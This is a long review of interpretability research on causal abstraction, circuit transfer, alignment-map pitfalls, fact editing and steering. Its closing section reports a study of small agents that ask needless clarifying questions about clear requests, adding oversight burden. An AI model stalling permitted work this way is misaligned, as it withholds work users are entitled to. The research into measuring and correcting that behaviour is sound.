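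On Llama-3.1 8B, loading did at least as well as two probes trained on 2,000 labelled problems in digits. But the entropy of the model's next word, which measures its uncertainty and requires no knowledge of its internals, explained slightly more of the variation than loading did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). In all three languages, loading contributed some information that the other predictors didn't. For somebody who only wants to catch errors, entropy is the better place to start, and loading can be added if the extra accuracy is worth the work.

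The circuit also has to come from problems that the model can solve. When the researchers built it from digit problems that Llama got wrong, the correlation with correctness in English fell from 0.38 to −0.05.

### Simplified models that depart from the original

Huang et al. and de Varda et al. ran the model on each new input and examined its activations. Predicting the model's behaviour from a simplified description alone is harder. Friedman, Lampinen et al. (2024) tested such descriptions in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers they had trained to close 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

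To choose the right closing bracket, the network's second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing lists of numbers, called keys and queries, that represent positions in the sequence. The researchers kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, then ran this simplified network alongside the original.

With just four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost every time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

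Another simplification, which forced the layer to put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, made the opposite error. It matched the original model well on every test except sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for such gaps. Researchers who choose the directions using familiar data may miss a feature that appears only in new data. They may also discard a feature that is present but accounts for little of the variation, even if the network depends on it for hard cases. In the bracket network, the simplified version captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. A causal model with a low-dimensional subspace for each variable could have the same problem.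 Distributed alignment search should be less likely to discard an important feature, though, because it chooses directions by their effect on the output.

The researchers found similar gaps in code-completion networks trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head that helps with such copying reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make a simplification less accurate.

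These networks had only two or four layers, but larger models can also change how they work on unusual inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study language models and found that subtle typos and jailbreak prompts make the models use more internal features than usual.

### Circuits that depend on the wording

Network C changes procedure when the sign of c changes. Language models may do something similar when the wording of a prompt changes. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from one task, which was to choose a singular or plural verb to match its subject. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

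The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template for the name task, for a number-comparison task, and in the small model Pythia-160m.

They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one.

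The researchers also tested whether training networks to have few nonzero weights, as Gao's team did, makes different templates share a circuit. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser networks. But in one comparison, overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the networks may just have reused the same parts for many purposes.

Some of the variation probably comes from the circuit search rather than the model. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a prompt for the name task on which the standard method failed to find a small circuit that reproduced GPT-2's behaviour, although small circuits it found on paraphrases of the prompt did reproduce that behaviour. The components the model used for the different wordings must therefore have had more in common than the circuits suggested. Such noise can't easily explain why templates form two clear groups,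 but it makes low overlap between two single-prompt circuits weak evidence of different mechanisms.

It isn't obvious what makes a circuit the same on another input. It could contain the same components, do the same job or reproduce the model's output equally well. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls this the problem of circuit identity. For anyone who wants to use a circuit, the practical test is whether it still reproduces the model's behaviour on new inputs.

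### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on four tasks and three models (GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, such as a variant of the name task with three people instead of two. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and another 200 for testing it.

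Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on the test prompts of variant j. The loss from using the wrong variant's circuit is

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

The researchers resampled the test prompts to estimate how much faithfulness varies by chance, and counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss was larger than that. The circuits contained the top 5% of each model's connections. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants:

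| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In 93 of the 136 pairs (68%), at least one circuit failed on the other variant. Each pair has two transfers, one in each direction, and 100 of the 272 transfers (37%) failed. About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so these rates describe that task better than they describe language models in general. A failure means only that the loss was larger than chance would explain, so some losses may be too small to matter.

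Other differences in faithfulness were large. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

Many one-way transfers may occur because a circuit for a harder task can also handle an easier one. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. Researchers who want a circuit that carries over should therefore include the harder variants when they look for it.

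However, including more variants can make a circuit easier to misinterpret. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and the box task in equal parts, the standard method returned one circuit for Llama with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It was at least as faithful as the separate circuits, which failed badly on each other's task. Most of the combined circuit's connections appeared in one separate circuit but not the other. A circuit can thus hold on a wide range of inputs because it contains several mechanisms, and anyone who interprets it as a single procedure will misunderstand the model.

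Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping separated the two variants well. For the other pairs, the circuits found from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### A fair comparison with attribution

These studies don't show that causal models do better than feature attributions on new inputs, because none of them tested input attributions as a rival predictor. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It wouldn't be hard to run one on Huang and colleagues' prompts, which are public. *OOD-Prediction*, a page from the Stanford lab AIMS, lists 142,805 items from the dataset, each labeled with whether the model answered correctly.

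Both methods would have to predict the same thing, such as whether an answer is right, and they should start from the same knowledge. Counterfactual simulation uses a causal model that specifies which parts of the prompt matter, such as the price and its two bounds. An attribution method could use the same information by computing Integrated Gradients for the model's answer and scoring the answer by the share of total absolute attribution that falls on those parts. If much of the attribution falls on a typo or a currency sign, the answer is probably less reliable.

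Researchers would have to choose the baseline and every other setting using only familiar prompts, and allow both methods the same amount of computation. The comparison should also include confidence and entropy, since they take little computation and sometimes perform best. *Inside-Out* (2026) argues that such output-based measures are often unreliable for vision transformers, and derives measures from circuits for choosing and monitoring models without labelled data.

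Attribution might do well on the exam questions with the extra option "The correct answer is A", because it should give those words a high score when they influence the model's answer. It would probably do worse when the model uses the right words but makes a mistake in a later step. De Varda and colleagues had success with gradient scores for internal units, which suggests a third method to compare, one that needs neither a causal model nor labelled answers. If it predicted as well as counterfactual simulation, the advantage on new inputs would come from looking inside the network, and a causal model would add little to predictions of this kind.

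## Whether the evidence singles out one causal model

A causal model that predicts a network's behaviour well may still describe the wrong computation, because a different causal model could make the same predictions. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with the modelling assumptions, determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* extends the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that can pass a given set of tests. Two explanations that pass are rivals if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

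We can't tell networks A and B apart from their inputs and outputs, but we can with a single interchange intervention. Interventions don't always give such a clear answer.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One algorithm for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the answers. Another checks for "x₁ without x₂" and "x₂ without x₁" and returns 1 if either holds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains a network on XOR to find out which algorithm it uses. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so it is small enough to examine every possible circuit.

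They first ran each circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit. The gate's value had to be readable from the unit's activation and had to follow from the values of the gates before it. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

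Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one causal model. The researchers wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' inner variables. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

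A logic gate with two inputs is easy to match, since there are only four combinations of inputs to get right. Networks trained on a harder task, computing up to four gates at once, had significantly fewer explanations per gate. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either, and it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation of a network because it uses one more unit.

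### When the map does the computing

The XOR experiments matched variables directly to groups of units, without the learned alignment map used in distributed alignment search. Researchers usually restrict that map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Network B shows what can go wrong without a restriction. Suppose that one of its layers holds p = a × c, q = b × c and a copy of c, which is never 0, and that the next layer outputs p + q. We can describe the same layer by three other numbers:

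- s = (p + q) / c
- c
- p

This loses no information, because q = s × c − p. We can test the hypothesis that B computes a + b with the same base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 1, 5). On the source input, s is 25/5 = 5. We put this value into the base run, keeping c = 3 and p = 3. Translating back gives q = 5 × 3 − 3 = 12, so the output is 3 + 12 = 15, as the hypothesis predicts. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% even though B never computes a + b and the map does the necessary division and multiplication.

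*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a general result of this kind. With no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
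4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The paper argues that these conditions are reasonable. It proves, for example, that transformers with random parameters almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs a map that works like an enormous lookup table:

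1. Because the inputs can be listed, so can the activation patterns that occur in a layer. A single real number has far more possible values than there are patterns. The map can therefore re-code the patterns so that each new coordinate, by itself, identifies the whole pattern.
2. Let one coordinate stand for the algorithm's variable. Since it identifies the input, we can look up the value that the variable should have.
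3. An interchange intervention combines this coordinate from the source with the other coordinates from the base. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the answer that the algorithm would give.
4. If the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, we are free to decide which activations it translates back to. Choose an unused pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Condition 3 guarantees that there are enough of them.
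5. Do the same for every layer that holds a variable.

All the network contributes to the match under intervention is the ability to produce each answer.

The researchers also trained maps, using reversible neural networks, because a proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. They tried the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's inner variable recorded which of the two names the sentence repeats. For models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all, the IIA was 100% at every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because these models don't meet its fifth condition.

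The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave it nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage, including before training. An IIA of 100% may therefore reflect the map more than the network. The maps also worked on unseen test prompts, but not when those prompts used new names.

Claims about where a network stores a variable can also depend on the map used to find it. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps recovered the equality variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in all three layers.

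The dilemma in the paper's title is that a very flexible map makes the test meaningless, while a restricted one may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Researchers who trained probes on activations had the same difficulty deciding how complex a probe could be, and they never agreed on an answer.

### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output.

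An intervention on a single coordinate of a linear map has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the intervention reads and w the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other linear maps allow them to differ.

Suppose a language model has a coordinate g for the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. An intervention subtracts the base's g from the source's g, and for every unit of difference it adds 1 to the base's g and 1.5 to its n. If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", the difference is 2, so n becomes −1 + 3 = 2 and the model continues with "are". With base and source reversed, n falls to −4 and the verb stays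 singular. The intervention makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb, although g has no influence on n when the model runs normally.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always make such a connection if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. Rotations can also do this, but they need a wider separation because they can't amplify the difference.

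The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding a linear step on two coordinates. With such a map, they made the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1b. This example is fairly harmless, since nobody would propose it as a theory of English grammar. Running the model normally would also refute it, because the model doesn't use plural verbs after "the woman".

The second example is more worrying. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, so it plausibly has a variable for carrying the 1. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map seemed to succeed.

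The researchers checked the result in three ways:

- **Other effects.** They trained maps to connect the same carry signal to changes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 in the answer, instead of 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible method of addition changes the total by 7 when there is a carry.
- **Ablation.** Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%.
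- **The layout of the subspace.** They moved prompts to points all over the subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the agreement between a subject and its verb, singular prompts were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

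The ablation result would be weak evidence by itself, since networks can compensate for missing parts. But together, the three checks are convincing evidence that the map did not identify the variable Llama uses. Llama may still store a carry variable in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

### Defending linear maps

Requiring the map to be linear excludes some false matches. In network B, the output is p + q, so after any linear replacement it is the sum of one term that depends on the base and another that depends on the source. Under the hypothesis, the output should be the source's a + b multiplied by the base's c, and no such sum can equal that product for all inputs. With linear maps, the hypothesis therefore fails for B and passes for A, as it should.

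The restriction to linear maps needs a justification beyond giving the answers we want. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) suggest as a reason that if a linear map can extract information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks.

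The Pythia experiments also give linear maps some support. During training, IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely with linear maps than with non-linear ones. The researchers were inclined to see this as evidence for linear representations but admitted that they couldn't justify the inference formally. IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps may also learn part of the task.

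Requiring a linear map is a reasonable default that makes lookup tables much harder to build. It doesn't make explanations unique, because the rival accounts of XOR needed no learned map, and parasite features can pass even when the map is linear.

### Requiring the match to predict

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger argument of the same type, and they largely accept its conclusion. If we can use a mapping to control a network in the terms of an algorithm, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation.

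Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to help predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or both differ. If our explanation is that she judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she wasn't using the general algorithm. Similarly, an algorithm found in a network should apply to new inputs without anyone adjusting the map between the algorithm and the network. Geiger and colleagues think this is likely only if the map uses representations native to the network, and they cite Huang and colleagues, who successfully predicted a model's mistakes on altered prompts.

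The requirement is effective against the random Pythia models, whose perfect scores didn't hold when the names changed, but less effective against parasite features. In another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, Llama classified short reviews, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", as positive or negative. They trained a map to make the verdict depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The map worked even on sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, making the intended verdict 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

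Testing on new words therefore isn't enough if the test only checks whether the intervention still works. A harder test is to predict what the network will do without intervention, including where it will go wrong, and a parasite feature has no obvious way to help with that. Some rivals would still remain. The division map for network B works for all inputs with c ≠ 0, so new data of that kind would not expose it, and excluding it requires a restriction on the map.

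### Circuits that differ only on paper

Some of the apparently rival causal models may be compatible. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They built five sets of prompts, four using words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and one using a mix. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

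The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Different frequency bands gave different connections, and the circuits for rare words were systematically larger, but connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the internal representations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeated searches on the same band returned different circuits that did the same job. When several connections are partly redundant, tiny differences in the data can determine which ones the search keeps.

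A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the same circuit analysis detected the difference in all six. This makes the negative result for word frequency much more credible. There could still be very small differences, or specialisation at particular positions in the text or among the features inside a component.

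When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected connections, repeating the search, and trusting the connections that appear in most runs.

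Treating interchangeable circuits as one explanation is sensible, and it would probably shrink the list of 85 XOR circuits considerably. But we have to test whether circuits are interchangeable, and often they aren't. Over a third of the transfers that Rai and colleagues tried between variants of a task failed. Equivalence also depends on which changes we allow, since networks A and B are equivalent only as long as nobody sets their inner variables.

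Merging circuits doesn't show which of several algorithms the network uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If both XOR algorithms correctly predict the effects of their own interventions, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes would need a test for which the two algorithms predict different results, and such a test may not exist.

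### Attributions and the smaller question

Feature attributions mostly avoid this problem. The function, the method and the baseline determine the scores, so there is no search that could return a different set. Networks A and B get the same scores, which are correct for both.

Feature attributions are unique only because they have a narrower scope, covering the function but not the steps that compute it. The choice of method and baseline also leaves room for disagreement, as the choice of alignment map does. But a researcher can state the baseline in a sentence, and a reader who prefers another can recompute the scores. It is much harder to tell how much of the computation a learned alignment map performs itself.

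## Whether finding a mechanism shows where to change behaviour

An engineer may not care which of several causal models is true, as long as they all point to the part of the network that needs changing. This assumes that knowing where a network computes a behaviour tells us where to alter it, but experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found that location is a poor guide to whether a change will work. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of more than 200 papers around this assumption. In its framework, researchers first find the components responsible for a behaviour (localization), then manipulate them to improve the model.

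### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a language model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
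3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations at one position in a few adjacent layers. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect of that place.

Averaged over many facts, the effect was large in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues took these MLPs to be the model's memory for facts and designed an editing method, ROME, to rewrite them. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. The subject produces a list of activations k, the key, and the matrix returns v = Wk, which carries what the model associates with the subject. To change the fact, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the later layers give the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that k returns v*. The simplest such change is

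W_new = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which has no effect on keys perpendicular to k. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects to limit the damage to them. It works very well. In the language model GPT-J, edits at layer 6 raised the probability of the new answer by 99% of the greatest possible amount, on average.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this apparent success for localization in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect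 raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits with ROME succeeded almost completely in every layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much unexplained, yet tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added nearly that much when the model was trained to answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same situation as in tracing.

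### How both results can be true

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. Suppose, to simplify, that a model answers "Seattle" whenever this total is positive, and that layers 5, 10 and 15 contribute 0, 4 and 0. Tracing will correctly identify layer 10, but changing the contribution of layer 5 or layer 15 to −6 would change the answer just as well as an edit to layer 10. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar for real models: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this account, an edit can work at layers other than the one where tracing finds the information, as long as it can override that information from there.

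Tracing did give a rough guide to where to edit. ROME works better at the last piece of the subject's name, where tracing effects are large, than at other positions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that edits also worked best at this position in models that fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers were the early to middle ones, which roughly matched the tracing results. Because the match wasn't exact, they chose the layers by measuring edit success directly.

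Even with the right location, edits in these models often failed when the new answer was several word pieces long. The editing method had prepared the model to answer only when every piece was still blank, but the model fills in some pieces before others and so passes through half-finished answers. Park and Jo recovered most of the lost performance by including half-finished answers in the search for v*. This fix depended on knowing how the model produces an answer, which a map of where it stores facts does not show.

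### What a successful edit proves

Many researchers also reason in the opposite direction, taking a successful edit as proof that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and made the model more truthful by steering them. Steering random heads with the same method was much less effective.

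But the steering vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, which favoured the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, and confined the addition to those heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as training without that restriction. At random sets of 16 heads, it often worked just as well. Editing a single head was also as effective for five of 24 heads picked at random, although none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A successful edit shows that changing a given part of the model can change a behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model normally computes the behaviour there.

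### Sign errors in five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran the most thorough comparison of locating a behaviour and changing it. They studied a mistake language models sometimes make in long calculations, where they write one wrong sign but do everything else correctly. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where the method required a plus.

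The researchers tested five models on two tasks. One was computing determinants of 4 × 4 matrices, where the terms alternate in sign. The other was integration by parts, ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du, where every use of the formula introduces another minus sign. They collected 3,253 solutions, 1,528 with a sign error and 1,725 without. They used 1,000 of these to choose layers and settings, and reserved the rest for testing. Before testing each model on its reserved cases, they recorded six predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. Four of the six failures were narrow misses for Gemma, whose strongest layers were not the ones they had chosen.

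To find where a model settles on a sign, the researchers converted each layer's activations into scores (logits) for the next symbol, as if that layer were the last. The lead of the written sign is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. Among all the reserved determinant errors, including those with smaller final leads, the share was only 61% for Qwen and 52% for Mistral.

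They then tried to change the sign by subtracting a single direction, which separates minus from plus, at a few late layers. The table gives the share of minus signs that changed at the highest of three strengths, with both sets of cases combined:

| Model | Wrong solutions: determinants | Wrong solutions: integration | Correct solutions: determinants | Correct solutions: integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
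| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

On the reserved cases alone, the success rate on wrong solutions ranged from 4% for Phi-4 to 93% for Llama on integration, though the 93% is 13 of only 14 cases. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs, so the effect is specific to the chosen direction. The researchers had predicted from the first set of cases that Phi-4 would be hard to change, and it was.

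Even where success rates were high, the intervention fell well short of controlling the behaviour. The direction represents minus signs whether or not they are correct, and subtracting it from Llama also ruined nearly every correct one. Anyone using it to fix mistakes would already have to know which signs were wrong.

### Why the same intervention worked so differently

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of late layer. A fixed layer, or stamp, pushes towards a minus sign regardless of what the model is writing. An adaptive layer, or amplifier, pushes towards whichever sign the model is about to write. Qwen has two fixed layers. A layer between them opposes their push when the model writes a plus, and Qwen tends to make mistakes when this opposition is too weak. Llama's final layer is adaptive.

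This difference helps predict which signs the intervention will affect. In wrong solutions to determinants, it changed 29 of Llama's 68 plus signs but none of Qwen's 104. The paper also concludes that subtraction is more effective on fixed layers than on adaptive ones. Its results fit this conclusion poorly, since Llama's minus signs changed more often than Qwen's on both tasks.

Phi-4's large margins are a better explanation for its resistance. On determinants, its wrong signs led by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to 1. The other models' medians were at most about 7.5. Subtracting the direction reduced Phi-4's lead by a little under half, so the wrong sign was still far ahead. At four times the strength, subtraction changed 12 of 57 determinant errors at one layer and 29 of 40 integration errors at another.

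Phi-4 is also highly redundant. About 15 of its layers push towards the written sign, and the two the researchers had singled out supply only 19% of the MLPs' total push on determinants. Mean-ablating the top 15 layers lowered the lead by just 1.3 logits, although this method may understate their combined contribution. Llama is redundant too, but less so. On integration, removing the sign direction from five late layers reduced its lead from 14.6 to 7.5, twice the effect of removing it from the best single layer.

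The paper describes Phi-4's mechanism as the best located of the five, because the lead peaked late in 97% of its determinant errors and in all of its integration errors. That seems too generous, because on the reserved determinant errors, removing the sign direction from the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.2 logits, while removing it from five random layers lowered the lead by 2.7 on average. The peak shows when the sign becomes visible in the activations, but not which layers are responsible for it.

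Another experiment replaced a late layer's output with its average over correct solutions to see whether this would repair errors. When those solutions had the same written sign as the error, the replacement fixed 8 of 189 errors at one of Llama's layers and none at another. The late layers apparently do much the same thing in right and wrong solutions, so knowing which layers write the sign doesn't explain why they sometimes write the wrong one.

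*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies models that fail to combine two skills. In a model with half a billion parameters, intervening on all the layers recovered 44 percentage points, and intervening on only the first third recovered 39. The paper treats this as evidence of where the intervention works, and states that it is not evidence of where the failure begins.

### Self-repair

Phi-4's layers push towards the same sign even without intervention. Networks can also change what they do in response to an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so would encourage a network to develop backups.

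In GPT-2's circuit for the name task, other heads made up for the loss of the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two heads that normally make the right name less likely. These heads lower the score of a word that earlier components already favour. Without the name movers, earlier components favour the right name less, so the two heads lower its score less. Self-repair can therefore arise without any part of the network detecting the damage or switching on a backup.

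*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested how common self-repair is by removing individual attention heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 2 logits to the right word and nothing compensates, removing it should lower that word's logit by 2. For many heads in the later layers, the drop was smaller because the rest of the model partly compensated.

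Self-repair makes localization less useful for control and ablation results harder to interpret. Someone who correctly identifies the component behind an unwanted behaviour may remove that component and find that much of the behaviour remains.

### Training only the located layers

Fine-tuning could avoid some of these problems, because training can adjust many weights until the behaviour changes. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested whether it helps to train only the layers where a decision takes place. They studied small agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user might write "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there is only one such draft, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Four of their five models asked needless questions for more than 80% of clear requests.

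In each model, the researchers first found a direction that predicts whether the model is about to ask a question or act. They then set the activations' coordinate along that direction to a value well inside the range for acting. At the best layer, this turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions. Phi-4 switched in all 24 test cases, although it had hardly responded to steering in the study of sign errors. Resistance to steering evidently depends on the behaviour and the intervention as well as on the model.

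They then trained two LoRA additions per model, using the same corrections and the same settings. One covered only a band of layers around the located decision, and the other covered all layers. To pass, a trained model had to meet four conditions:

- A simulated overseer has to step in at most half as often.
- The overseer's total workload, which includes time spent watching, falls by at least half.
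- The model asks at most 10 fewer justified questions, out of about 100.
- Its score on a general test falls by at most 5 points.

The results differed sharply between models:

| Model | Runs passed: located band | Runs passed: all layers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: 11 to 14 justified questions lost |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Band: the model never asks anything |
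| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: 12 to 15 justified questions lost |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Band: 51 to 92 justified questions lost |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: workload fell too little in two runs |

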